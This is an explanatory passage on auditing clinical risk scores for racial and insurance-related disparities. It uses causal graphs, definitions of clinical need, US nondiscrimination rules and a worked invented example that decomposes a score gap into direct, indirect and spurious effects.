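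Plečko and Bareinboim defend their choice with the example of redlining, in which lenders reject applications from certain zip codes and so disproportionately exclude minorities. They say that a two-headed arrow between race and location acknowledges the association without claiming that one affects the other. But the template has no ordinary arrow from race to location, which means it assumes that race does not affect location. That assumption is false if landlords and lenders treat people differently by race, because race then influences where people live.

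Whether a socioeconomic variable is a confounder or a mediator probably depends on which period of the patient's life it describes. A child gets both race and a first address from the same parents, so the deprivation of a childhood neighborhood is arguably a confounder. An adult's income and current address may be mediators, because employers, schools and landlords have had decades to respond to that person's race. Health records usually contain only the current address. If it is a mediator and the analyst treats it as a confounder, the analyst will count the extra readmissions that come from living in a poor area as spurious and underestimate the effect of race.

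Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, measure earlier use of health care as visits per year and treat it as a confounder. They argue that it is a proxy for social conditions that records omit, including access to care and trust in the health system. But they also write that disparities in access and trust lead to disparities in use. If group membership causes those disparities in access and trust, visits are a mediator, and treating them as a confounder hides one of the main ways a health system can fail a group.

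A second problem arises in either block. Illness and access both affect the number of visits, so visits are a collider. If group B has worse access, a patient in group B with three visits a year is probably sicker than a patient in group A with the same number. Comparing patients with equal visits can therefore make membership of group B itself look harmful, unless the record captures illness fully.

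**Comorbidities.** Kashyap and colleagues classify illnesses known at the start of a visit or stay as confounders, while Plečko, Secombe and colleagues classify chronic health as a mediator. Either choice can be right, depending on the question. Earlier illnesses are part of the starting point if the question is what happens to patients from admission onward. But if the question is why one group has more readmissions, they are part of the answer, because group membership may have affected diet, work, housing and treatment for years. Classifying them as confounders labels a group's worse chronic health as spurious, which readers could easily take to mean that the group's circumstances did not contribute to it.

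### Reversing one arrow in the invented example

In the invented example so far, poor insurance leads to severe illness. Suppose instead that severe illness causes people to lose their jobs and, with them, their private insurance. Both explanations can fit the same data.

Take younger patients in group A. According to the original formula, 20% are on Medicaid or uninsured, and 30% of these are severely ill, which makes 6% of all younger patients in the group. Of the other 80%, 10% are severely ill, which makes another 8%. In total, 14% are severely ill. The same figures can be read in the opposite order: 14% fall severely ill, and 6/14 of them, or 42.9%, end up on Medicaid or uninsured. Repeating this for each set of patients gives:

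| Invented example, illness first | Severely ill | On Medicaid or uninsured, if severely ill | On Medicaid or uninsured, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, younger | 14% | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| Group A, older | 34% | 29.4% | 15.2% |
| Group B, younger | 20% | 75.0% | 43.8% |
| Group B, older | 40% | 62.5% | 41.7% |

These rates generate the same table of patients as before, so the prediction model and its marginal Shapley values are also the same. But at either age, severe illness is now 6 percentage points more common in group B than in group A for reasons other than insurance. That extra illness accounts for 1.8 points of the gap, which move from the insurance path to the severity path. It also causes some people in group B to lose private insurance, which moves slightly less than another 0.1 point to the severity path.

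| Invented example: part of the gap (points) | Insurance affects illness | Illness affects insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance path | 3.3 | about 1.4 |
| Severity path | 0 | about 1.9 |
| Age | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Group label | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.1 |

A hospital that accepts illness as a reason for different scores would accept a difference of about 1.9 points under one graph and none under the other. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives another example of this problem, with two graphs that generate the same joint distribution but lead to different judgments about fairness.

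Both arrows probably exist. This kind of causal graph cannot contain a loop, so the analyst has to split the variable by date, for example into coverage a year before admission and coverage at discharge. Few records follow people long enough to do this.

### What the data can test

A missing arrow usually implies that two variables are independent once certain others are known, and an analyst can check this against the data. The standard fairness model has an arrow between every pair of its blocks, so it implies no independence that could be checked, and any table of patients fits it.

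More detailed graphs can be tested against data. The original graph of the invented example has no arrow between age and insurance and none from group to severe illness. It therefore implies that, within each group, coverage is the same at both ages, and that patients of the same age and coverage are equally likely to be severely ill in either group. If real data contradicted either implication, the graph would be wrong.

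Passing both tests is weaker evidence. The reversed graph has arrows from age to insurance and from group to illness, and it passes only because their effects happen to cancel exactly. For example, severely ill patients in group A lose private insurance less often if they are older (29.4% compared with 42.9%), which offsets the higher rate of severe illness among older patients.

Algorithms that learn graphs from data generally assume *faithfulness*, meaning that such exact cancellations do not occur. With data from enough patients, they could therefore find the original arrow in the invented example. This is harder with real records, because coverage usually varies with age and groups with the same coverage may still differ in illness.

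*Responses to Stress*, a study of touch avoidance in Italy, explains how the PC algorithm, a widely used method, infers the direction of arrows. In a chain of three variables where X and Z are each linked to Y but not to each other, the arrows can be arranged in four ways. Only X → Y ← Z makes X and Z independent at first and associated once Y is known. The other three all make X and Z independent once Y is known, so the test cannot distinguish them. In the study's data, gender and avoidance of touch with the opposite sex had a correlation of 0.05, but each was clearly correlated with avoidance of touch with one's own sex (0.37 and 0.61). Conditioning on that third variable raised the correlation between the first two to 0.25 in absolute value, so the algorithm pointed both arrows at the third.

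### Learned graphs and expert graphs

Nagesh and colleagues compared their expert's graph for heart failure with graphs from four algorithms. Ignoring direction, the expert's graph had 27 connections. The closest algorithm found 10 of them and added 3 others. The most conservative algorithm found 6 and added 1.

They then computed the effects of gender on death under the expert's graph and under one learned graph. Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both. Every other covariate was a mediator in the expert's graph but a confounder in the learned one. Switching from the expert's graph to the learned one changed the direct effect from −6.9% to +3.2% and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. Neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero, and the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39%, so the changes of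 sign may be noise. The change in the covariates' roles is a firmer result, although it does not show which graph was right. The expert's graph came from one person and the medical literature, and it contained loops, which most algorithms for learning causal graphs rule out.

Algorithms do better with some outside knowledge. *Immunometabolic Pathways*, a study of depression and heart disease, used a version of the PC algorithm in which the analyst first assigns variables to time points, which prevents arrows from later variables to earlier ones. *A longitudinal causal graph analysis investigating modifiable risk factors and obesity* also built time order into a graph for European children and adolescents. Different choices in the analysis gave slightly different graphs, but in all of them earlier behavior was linked to adolescents' body mass index only indirectly. In a hospital's data, the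 analyst can put race first and the score last, but if insurance and diagnosis have the same date in the record, time order does not show which way the arrow between them should point.

Experts can supply facts that are missing from the data, such as who qualifies for Medicaid and how long an application takes. They can also base a graph on published evidence, as *Ethnoracial disparities in breast cancer treatment time and survival* does with a systematic review. But experts from different fields may draw different graphs. *Relative impact of genetic ancestry and neighborhood socioeconomic status on all-cause mortality*, a study of African Americans, draws two on purpose, one from a biomedical perspective and one from the social sciences.

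In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three algorithms on the same census data and found that paths relevant to fairness could be present, absent or unresolved depending on the algorithm. They recommend considering every defensible graph and accepting "undetermined" as a valid result, which is a good approach for audits. In the invented example, the 2.0 points for the group label and the −3.2 points for age are the same whichever way the arrow between insurance and illness runs, so the analyst can report them as single figures. The insurance path depends on the arrow's direction, so it should be reported as a range, from about 1.4 to 3.3 points. Alternative graphs are worth drawing only for arrows that informed people dispute and that would change what the hospital does.

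Zanna and colleagues also distinguish doubt about an arrow from disagreement over whether a path is acceptable. Better data might show that illness usually comes before the loss of insurance, but they would not show whether a hospital should let insurance affect a patient's score.

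## Deciding which differences count as clinical need

A causal graph shows the routes by which group membership could affect a patient's score or care, but it does not show which of those routes are fair. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Context is all you need*, give two examples that would look alike in a graph. Sickle cell disease, which is caused by an inherited form of hemoglobin, is more common among Black patients, so a doctor has more reason to test for it when a Black patient has acute chest symptoms. Black patients also receive less pain relief, because some clinicians hold false beliefs about them. In both cases, the graph has an arrow from race to an intermediate variable and another from that variable to treatment. The analyst has to know what the intermediate variable is and judge whether it should affect treatment.

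In medicine the usual standard is *clinical need*, which covers differences in health status, in whether a treatment is appropriate and, in some definitions, in what patients prefer. It is difficult to decide which differences belong under it.

### The Institute of Medicine definition

The best-known US definition of a disparity in care comes from the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine. In 1999, Congress asked it to study racial differences in care that known factors such as insurance did not explain. Its 2003 report, *Unequal Treatment*, defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to clinical need, patients' preferences, the appropriateness of the treatment or "access-related factors", such as insurance and income. The committee excluded access-related factors because of Congress's request, but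 it called the separation artificial and thought these factors were probably the greatest barriers to equitable care.

Researchers who measure disparities have generally read the definition more broadly. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) exclude differences due to health but include those that arise through income, so they found larger disparities in mental health care than competing methods did. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, uses the same reading but acknowledges that it is only one way to implement the definition. When a study cites "the IOM definition", it is worth checking whether the study counts differences due to insurance as disparities.

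*Unequal Treatment* accepts a patient's preference as a reason for different care only if the patient has a full and accurate understanding of the options. A patient who declines surgery because nobody explained it properly does not meet this standard, but health records rarely show what the patient understood.

### Rank and replace

The broader definition leads to a hypothetical question: how much care would Black patients have used if they had been as healthy as White patients but had kept their own incomes and insurance? Working with Thomas McGuire and Jeanne Miranda, Cook (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Mental Health Care Disparities, 2000–2004*, answered it with a national survey of 67,581 adults and a method called *rank and replace*:

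1. Fit one model that predicts use of care from race, health and socioeconomic variables together.
2. For each person, multiply the health variables by their coefficients and add them up. This gives a single index of health.
3. Rank people by this index within their own group, and give each Black or Hispanic person the index of the White person at the same rank.
4. Predict everyone's care again, leaving race, income, education, region and insurance as they were. The remaining difference between the groups' averages is the disparity.

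Earlier versions replaced each health variable separately and randomly added or removed diagnoses until each was equally common across groups. Cook argues that changing a single index gives a more plausible hypothetical population.

In 2003–2004, 18.1% of White adults and 9.2% of Black adults had any spending on mental health care, an unadjusted difference of 8.9 percentage points. Rank-and-replace adjustment reduced this difference to 6.2 points. For Hispanic adults, it reduced the difference from 8.9 to 6.8 points. The adjustment can also widen a gap. Spending per person was $111 lower for Hispanic adults than for White adults before adjustment and $184 lower after it. The unadjusted difference of $77 between Black and White adults was not statistically significant.

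Cook describes the method as a middle path between two extremes. An unadjusted comparison counts every difference as disparity, including differences that arise because Hispanic adults are younger. Adjusting for everything counts only differences between people with the same health, income and insurance. The choice of method affected the estimated trend as well as the size of the disparity. Between 2000–2001 and 2003–2004, the adjusted disparity for Black adults grew significantly, from 5.1 to 6.2 points. The unadjusted difference grew by a similar amount, from 8.0 to 8.9 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

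Even the middle path involves judgment about individual variables. Cook counts region as a socioeconomic variable and marital status as a health variable, because marital status is correlated with mental health. Another analyst could reasonably classify either one differently.

### Four answers for the invented example

The Institute of Medicine definition is about care, while the invented example is about a risk score. The same rules apply to the score if the hospital uses it to decide who is offered follow-up care.

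In the invented formula, the health index is 10 points for being older plus 30 for severe illness, so a patient's index is 0, 10, 30 or 40. In group A, 13.6% of patients have an index of 40, 8.4% have 30 and 26.4% have 10. In group B the shares are 8%, 16% and 12%. Rank and replace gives group B the same distribution as group A, which raises group B's average index from 9.2 to 10.6 points and its average score from 18.7% to 20.1%. That is 3.5 points above group A. Other rules give other answers:

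| Rule (invented example) | What remains in the gap | B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Everything | 2.1 |
| Adjust for age and severity | Group label (2.0) and insurance (1.5) | 3.5 |
| Adjust for age, severity and insurance | Group label (2.0) | 2.0 |
| Adjust for age, and count illness due to poor insurance as disparity | Group label (2.0), insurance (1.5) and illness due to insurance (1.8) | 5.3 |

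The first and third answers are nearly equal only because the effects of age and insurance almost cancel out. An analyst who saw the gap barely change after full adjustment might wrongly conclude that age and insurance were unimportant.

The answer is 2.0 under the literal wording of *Unequal Treatment*, which excludes access-related factors, and 3.5 under the reading McGuire and Cook use.

Choi's method is also meant to implement the broader reading, but it produces yet another result. It uses *propensity scores*, the probability that a patient with given characteristics belongs to the minority group. Weighting patients by these scores can make two groups alike in health, income and education. Choi then partly reverses the weighting to restore each group's own income and education. People of equal socioeconomic status then have the same mix of health in both groups, but the groups' overall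 health may still differ.

Suppose the analyst applies Choi's weights to the invented example, with insurance as the socioeconomic variable and group B's health as the standard. The weights give patients in group A the same ages and illness as patients in group B with the same insurance. Fewer patients in group A are on Medicaid or uninsured, so 18% are severely ill, compared with 24% in group B. Group A's average score becomes 13.4%, and the gap is 5.3 points. That gap includes 1.8 points from illness due to poor insurance, which rank and replace excludes because it makes the groups equally ill. An analyst who chooses between these methods for technical reasons also decides whether that illness counts as disparity.

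Choi tested the method on 5,380 intensive care patients, some of whom received a right heart catheter, a thin tube that measures pressure in the heart. Black patients were 1.86 percentage points less likely than White patients to receive one. After adjusting for everything, they were 1.51 points more likely, while Choi's method estimated that they were 0.35 points less likely. Both adjusted figures use Black patients' health as the standard. When the standard was the combined health of both groups, Choi's method estimated that Black patients were 2.44 points less likely to receive a catheter. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they illustrate how much the rule matters but are weak evidence of a disparity in catheter use.

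In the catheter data, Choi treats lower use as a disadvantage because doctors at the time believed that the catheter helped. But the original study found worse survival among patients who received it. Equal use would have benefited the group that received it less often only if the catheter worked.

### When poor insurance causes the illness

The 1.8 points are the hardest to classify. One reason to count them as disparity is that they would not exist if the two groups had the same coverage. If the analyst excludes them, a health system that lets people become sicker and then treats them according to their illness will appear to have no disparity.

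The argument against removing insurance's effect on severity is that a sicker patient needs care whatever the cause. Suppose a hospital treats the whole influence of insurance as unfair and removes it from the invented score. Being on Medicaid or uninsured adds 5 points directly and another 6 on average by making severe illness more likely. To cancel both while keeping the points for severity, the formula would have to subtract 6 points from every patient on Medicaid or uninsured. An uninsured patient whose lack of coverage led to severe illness would then score lower than an equally ill patient with private insurance, and would be less likely to get follow-up.

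Both arguments are sound because they apply to different questions. A study of how unequal coverage affects the two groups should include the 1.8 points, and a score used to distribute care should keep them because they reflect real illness.

Gorenshtein and colleagues propose testing whether an association would persist in a world without discriminatory care or unsupported assumptions about the group. Whether the 1.8 points pass this test depends on which association the analyst examines. The association between severe illness and readmission would clearly persist, but the association between group B and severe illness might not, if one regards unequal coverage as a form of discrimination.

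The direction of causation between insurance and illness also matters. If severe illness causes people to lose their insurance, adjusting for age alone still gives 5.3 points, but the argument for counting that difference as disparity is weaker because poor coverage is no longer the reason for the extra illness.

### Formal versions of the same judgment

Computer scientists have written similar rules in terms of causal graphs. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a *resolving variable* as one that the protected attribute affects in a way the analyst accepts. Any route through a resolving variable is then acceptable. If severe illness is resolving in the invented example, the unacceptable routes are the group label and the direct points for insurance, which together make 3.5 points. (Age plays no part, because the definition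 follows only arrows that lead away from the protected attribute.)

They also define *proxy discrimination*, which occurs when intervening to set a proxy's value would change the predictions. In the invented example, setting everyone's insurance to Medicaid or none, instead of private, would raise the average score by 11 points, so the score fails this test. The route from group to insurance to illness to score is acceptable under the earlier definition because illness is a resolving variable, but it counts as discrimination under this one because insurance is a proxy.

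Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, avoid this conflict by judging whole causal paths. The analyst lists the disallowed paths and fits a model that keeps the effect along them within a small bound. For example, a hospital could disallow the direct path from insurance to the score but allow the path through illness. This rule is the most flexible, but it works only if the analyst can separate the two paths using the data.

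Plečko and Bareinboim borrow the idea of *business necessity* from US employment law, which lets an employer keep a practice that disadvantages one group if the job requires it. In their framework, the analyst declares which variables are necessary and checks that no effect remains along the other routes. This rule is too coarse for the invented example if it is applied to whole blocks of variables. Accepting only the confounders as necessary leaves 5.3 points to justify, and accepting the mediators as well leaves 2.0. To get the 3.5-point answer, the analyst has to separate severe illness from insurance, which are in the same block.

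Epidemiologists call a covariate *allowable* if they accept it as a fair reason for a difference. Jackson (2021), in *Meaningful Causal Decompositions in Health Equity Research*, asks the analyst to list allowable covariates separately for the outcome and for whatever an intervention would change. For example, a hospital might compare readmissions among patients of the same age, and then ask how the gap would change if equally ill patients of the same age got equal follow-up. Age is allowable for the outcome, while age and severity are both allowable for follow-up. Separate lists work well when poor insurance has made a group sicker, because severity can justify giving someone more care without excusing the group's worse outcomes.

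None of these frameworks chooses the acceptable variables for the analyst. Gorenshtein and colleagues offer six questions for a panel of clinicians, methodologists and patients:

- Can anyone name a mechanism by which the variable affects the outcome?
- Would the association survive without discriminatory care?
- Is there a closer measure of the same thing?
- If the mechanism works through an individual finding, such as a symptom, has someone obtained it?
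- Does a guideline or a citable estimate support the difference?
- Does using the variable expand care or withhold it, and what would a mistake cost?

Insurance does well on the first question, since a patient who cannot afford medicine after discharge may well return to hospital, but badly on the third, because the hospital can ask whether the patient can afford the medicine. The questions are sensible, but the proposal is conceptual, and Gorenshtein and colleagues did not test whether different panels would give the same answers.

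### How the use of a score changes the answer

A doctor telling a patient and family how likely death is needs the most accurate estimate available. If insurance status improves the forecast, leaving it out would give some uninsured patients false reassurance. Using the same forecast to ration intensive care beds is harder to defend, because a patient whose chances are worse after years of poor access to care would then lose access again.

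When a hospital uses a score to allocate a program, it matters whether a higher score brings a patient more help or less. In the invented example it brings more follow-up, so the 5 points for being on Medicaid or uninsured direct help to people who may have trouble getting it elsewhere. The 2 points for group B are harder to justify, because they could move a patient in group B ahead of an equally ill patient in group A with the same age and insurance, and the example includes no mechanism to explain them. The predicted outcome also matters, since a program that uses past cost as a stand-in for need can underestimate the needs of people who received too little care.

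An analyst who is **auditing clinicians** should study their decisions rather than a forecast. Clinicians do not choose their patients' insurance, so one reasonable comparison is between patients with the same illness and coverage. In the invented example, this is the 2.0-point answer. But this comparison would miss a clinic that gives worse care to everyone on Medicaid, even though that would mostly affect group B. An audit of the whole hospital should therefore not adjust for insurance, as in the 3.5-point answer. A state deciding whether to expand Medicaid has reason to look at the 5.3 points, because it can change coverage.

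The analyst should write down the intended use and the rule for which differences count as clinical need before computing anything. With answers from 2.0 to 5.3 available for the same patients, it would be easy to choose the one that suits the hospital.

### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term includes both software and paper triage flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

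*45 CFR 92.210* (2024) gives hospitals and other covered organizations two continuing duties. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure" race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each tool. Neither provision mentions proxies. The invented model would be covered because it uses the group label and age. If the hospital removed both inputs, the duty to identify the model would probably no longer apply, even though insurance would still bring group differences into the score.

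A hospital can still violate the rule by using a tool that leaves out the listed characteristics. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that the rule also contains a general ban on discriminating through the use of these tools. That ban gives hospitals good reason to check for proxies, but the two specific duties don't prescribe a causal analysis or any other method.

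These duties remain in force in late 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list 92.210 among the affected provisions.

A new HHS rule could matter more for proxies. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the department will no longer use *disparate impact* to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group. A gap that arises through insurance is a typical case. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the new rule may make such gaps harder to challenge, although it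 does not remove the duties in 92.210.

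## Splitting the gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects

In the invented example, the answers to the question of clinical need range from 2.0 to 5.3 points, and each is a sum of effects along different paths. Those effects are easy to find because the example's formulas only add terms. For other models, an analyst needs definitions of the effects that work for any form of model, and a way to compute them from patient records. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) provides both for the standard fairness model.

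### Counterfactual notation

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened under different conditions. Let Y be a patient's score. Then Y(B) is the score the patient would have as a member of group B, and Y(A) is the score the same patient would have as a member of group A. For someone who really is in group A, Y(A) is the recorded score, and nobody observes Y(B). (Whether it makes sense to imagine a patient's race changing is a separate dispute.)

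E again stands for an average, and the vertical bar shows which patients it covers, so E[Y(B) | A] is the average score that group A's patients would have had as members of group B. Changing the group also changes whatever the group affects, which in the invented example is coverage and, through coverage, illness. Age is a confounder, so group A's patients would keep their own ages, but 50% of them would be on Medicaid or uninsured instead of 20%. The share with severe illness would be 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28, and the average score would be 21.9%.

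Mediators have counterfactual values too. Let W stand for all the mediators together, here insurance and severe illness, so that W(A) is the values they would take if the patient were in group A. The analyst can now write down the quantity on which the whole method depends:

Y(B, W(A)) = the score if the group changed to B but the mediators stayed as they would be in group A

This is a *nested* counterfactual because it contains another counterfactual, W(A). Plečko and Bareinboim point out that nobody could bring it about in the real world, since the patient would have to belong to one group for the outcome and the other for the mediators. But the hospital can compute it for a model's score. For a patient in group A, it can leave insurance and illness as recorded, change the group label and run the model again. In the invented example, this adds 2 percentage points, raising group A's average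 score from 16.6% to 18.6%.

### Three effects that add up to the gap

The decomposition goes from group A's average score to group B's in three steps, changing one thing at a time:

| Group label (invented example) | Insurance and illness as in | Ages as in | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Group A | Group A | 16.6% |
| B | Group A | Group A | 18.6% |
| B | Group B | Group A | 21.9% |
| B | Group B | Group B | 18.7% |

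Each effect is the difference between one row and the row above it:

Direct effect = E[Y(B, W(A)) | A] − E[Y(A) | A] = 18.6 − 16.6 = +2.0

Indirect effect = E[Y(B) | A] − E[Y(B, W(A)) | A] = 21.9 − 18.6 = +3.3

Spurious effect = E[Y(B) | B] − E[Y(B) | A] = 18.7 − 21.9 = −3.2

The direct effect is how much group A's scores would change if the model treated them as members of group B and nothing else changed. The indirect effect is the further change if their insurance and health also became what they would have been in group B. It consists of the 1.5 points that insurance adds straight to the score and the 1.8 that it adds through severe illness. The spurious effect is the difference in scores between two sets of people who all have group B's label and insurance and differ only in age. Group B is younger, so this effect is negative.

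The three effects add up to the gap of 2.1 points. They would add up to the gap for any model, because each intermediate average is added once and subtracted once. Zhang and Bareinboim write the last two effects as changes from group B back to group A and subtract them, which gives the same numbers. In papers that use this convention, an indirect effect with a minus sign in front of it may widen the gap.

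### Computing the effects from patient records

Counterfactual averages are useful only if the analyst can replace them with averages of real patients. Let w be a particular combination of mediator values and z a particular set of confounder values. Under the standard fairness model, the effects are sums over all w and z:

Direct: sum of (E[Y | B, w, z] − E[Y | A, w, z]) × P(w | A, z) × P(z | A)

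Indirect: sum of E[Y | B, w, z] × (P(w | B, z) − P(w | A, z)) × P(z | A)

Spurious: sum of E[Y | B, w, z] × P(w | B, z) × (P(z | B) − P(z | A))

E[Y | B, w, z] is the average score of patients in group B with mediator values w and confounder values z. P(w | A, z) is the share of group A's patients with confounder values z who have mediator values w, and P(z | A) is the share of group A with those confounder values. The formulas contain no counterfactual terms, so an analyst can estimate every part from a table of patients.

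In a linear model, the sums reduce to products of coefficients. In the invented example, the whole effect of insurance is 11 points, which gives 11 × 0.30 = 3.3. The whole effect of age is 16 points, which gives 16 × (−0.20) = −3.2.

The formulas rely on the standard fairness model's assumptions about hidden causes. They also require overlap, meaning both groups have patients at every age. If the outcome is actual readmission, the formula for the direct effect further requires group B to include patients with every combination of age, insurance and illness found in group A.

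*Cross-world independence* is harder to defend. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists it among the standard assumptions for nested counterfactuals. For readmission, it means that among patients of the same age, knowing how ill someone would be as a member of group A does not help predict whether that person would be readmitted as a member of group B with a given insurance and illness level. No experiment can test this, because nobody can be observed in both groups.

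An analyst explaining a model's score needs fewer assumptions, because the score is a fixed function of its inputs and cross-world independence therefore holds automatically. The analyst can compute the direct effect on group A without causal assumptions by running the model on group A's own records with the group label changed. For the indirect and spurious effects, the analyst still has to assume that group A's patients, had they belonged to group B, would have had the same insurance and illness as group B's patients of the same age.

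### Small gaps with large effects inside them

In the invented example, the 2.1-point gap is smaller than either the indirect or the spurious effect. If only about 7% of group B were older, instead of 20%, the gap would disappear, but the formula would still add 2 points for the label and insurance would still add 3.3 points.

In an extreme case that Zhang and Bareinboim simulated with 5,000 samples, a gap of 0.9 percentage points concealed direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each in opposite directions. A gap can also be large when both effects are zero. In another of their simulations, a company ignores religion and hires exactly those applicants who have more education, and education makes people less religious. Believers and non-believers then have completely different hiring rates, but the whole gap is spurious.

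Effects can also cancel within one path. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a woman than a man if the applicant is under 40, and 20 points less likely to hire a man if the applicant is over 40. The average direct effect of gender is zero because half the applicants are in each age group. The effect is 3.6 points among female applicants, because more of them are under 40, and 20 points among all applicants under 40. An analyst who finds no average direct effect should therefore also compute it within levels of the confounders, such as age bands.

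### When the effects interact

So far, every member of group B gets the same 2 points for the label. Suppose the invented formula also adds 10 points for group B patients who are on Medicaid or uninsured. Half of group B is, so the group's average score rises by 5 points and the gap becomes 7.1.

The direct effect now depends on how many patients lack private insurance. Changing the label adds 2 + 10 × 0.2 = 4.0 points with group A's insurance mix and 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.0 points with group B's. The indirect effect also depends on the label. Moving group A's patients to group B's insurance mix adds 3.3 points if they keep their own label and 6.3 points if they have group B's label.

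| Order of the steps (invented example with interaction) | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label first, then insurance | 4.0 | 6.3 | −3.2 | 7.1 |
| Insurance first, then label | 7.0 | 3.3 | −3.2 | 7.1 |

Both rows are correct. The decomposition has to change either the group label or insurance coverage first, and nothing in the data or the causal graph favors either order. The 3.0 points that move between the columns are the 10 extra points multiplied by the 30-percentage-point difference in coverage between the groups. They arise only when both the group label and coverage change, so they can't be attributed to either path alone.

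*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) gives these points a separate term. All the effects are then measured from group A to group B and add up. In the invented example, they are 4.0 for the direct effect, 3.3 for the indirect effect, 3.0 for their interaction and −3.2 for the spurious effect. The full version has a fifth term for interaction between causal and spurious effects, which is zero here but would not be if, say, the label added more points for older patients.

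This is the best way to report the result, because it also shows what different remedies would achieve. If the hospital deleted both group terms from the formula, the gap would fall by 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0 points. If group B instead had the same coverage as group A, the gap would fall by 3.3 + 3.0 = 6.3 points. Each remedy removes the same 3.0 points, so adding 7.0 and 6.3 to predict their combined effect would count those points twice. If a report has room for only one pair of figures, it should state which insurance mix the direct effect assumes.

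Plečko also proposes testing each interaction term against zero and omitting it if the data give no evidence for it. This keeps the report simple, but in a small hospital an interaction of 3 points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. When the outcome is the model's score, the analyst can examine the model itself for interactions. This needs particular care with logistic regression, which usually produces interactions on the percentage-point scale even if its equation has no term combining group and insurance.

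### Controlled, natural and interventional direct effects

The direct effect in the decomposition is a *natural* direct effect, meaning that each patient's mediators take the values they would naturally have in group A. Two other definitions are common. A *controlled* direct effect compares the groups after setting everyone's mediators to the same values. An *interventional* direct effect compares them after drawing each patient's mediator values at random from group A patients with the same confounders.

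| Direct effect (invented example with interaction) | Insurance | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Everyone has private insurance | 2.0 |
| Controlled | Everyone is on Medicaid or uninsured | 12.0 |
| Natural | Each patient has the insurance they would have in group A | 4.0 |
| Interventional | Each patient draws insurance at random from group A's patients of the same age | 4.0 |

Controlled direct effects suit a policy that would give everyone the same mediator values, such as universal coverage. Identifying them does not require assuming cross-world independence. But each combination of mediator values has its own controlled direct effect, and subtracting one from the total effect does not generally leave an indirect effect, so they cannot be used to split a gap into direct and indirect parts.

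The natural and interventional effects are equal here, and in the standard fairness model they lead to the same formula as long as the analyst draws all the mediators jointly. However, the natural effect concerns each patient's own insurance and needs the cross-world assumption for readmissions, while the interventional effect concerns only the distribution of insurance in the group, so it doesn't need that assumption. The interventional effect is usually enough for a hospital comparing groups.

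### The recanting witness

The 3.5-point estimate for the clinical need question counts only 1.5 of the 3.3 points attributed to insurance as disparity, so it requires separating the two routes by which insurance affects the score. In general, though, patient records reveal only the combined effect of the two routes.

To isolate the direct path from insurance to the score, the analyst has to set a patient's insurance to what it would be in group B while keeping illness as it would be with the insurance the patient would have in group A. The same person's insurance then has two values at once, one for the score and one for illness. In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who gives one account and then retracts it. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes a recanting witness as a variable that the protected attribute affects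 along a path under study, and that affects the outcome both along that path and along another that the analyst wants to leave unchanged.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that the effect along a path can be computed if and only if it has no recanting witness. The proof assumes no hidden variables and independent chance influences on different variables. The whole effect through insurance has no recanting witness, because both routes change together. Nor does any effect of group on illness that bypasses insurance, although the invented example has no such effect.

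The invented formula avoids the problem because insurance and illness add to the score separately. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is enough to separate the routes in a linear model. Suppose instead that severe illness adds 60 points for patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid and 30 for everyone else. The whole effect through insurance is then 6.7 points, but the part that goes straight from insurance to the score could be anything from 1.9 to 3.1.

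Its position in that range depends on how many people would lack private insurance whichever group they belonged to. The value is 3.1 if everyone who would lack it as a member of group A would also lack it as a member of group B, and 1.9 if nobody would lack it in both cases. The records can't be used to determine this, because each patient is observed in only one group. An analyst could assume that belonging to group B never improves anyone's coverage, which would fix the value at 3.1, but would have to justify that assumption without relying on the records.

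The usual alternative is to replace the recanting witness with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the insurance values of similar patients. This makes the effect along each route computable but changes its meaning. In the example with 60 points, the twin method gives 3.5 points for the route straight to the score and 2.7 for the route through illness, with 0.5 left over. The 3.5 is outside the range of possible values for the original effect. A twin effect is zero if the route affects nobody, so a nonzero result shows that the route exists.

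Le and colleagues compared the two kinds of effect when a path can raise the outcome for some people and lower it for others. Across four scenarios and 320 settings, the two kinds differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases and in which path was larger in 15% to 56%. The signs always match if each path works in the same direction for everyone, which is plausible for lack of insurance and illness. Even then, an analyst should be cautious about concluding that one route through insurance matters more than the other. It is safer to report the whole effect through insurance and give the split as a range.

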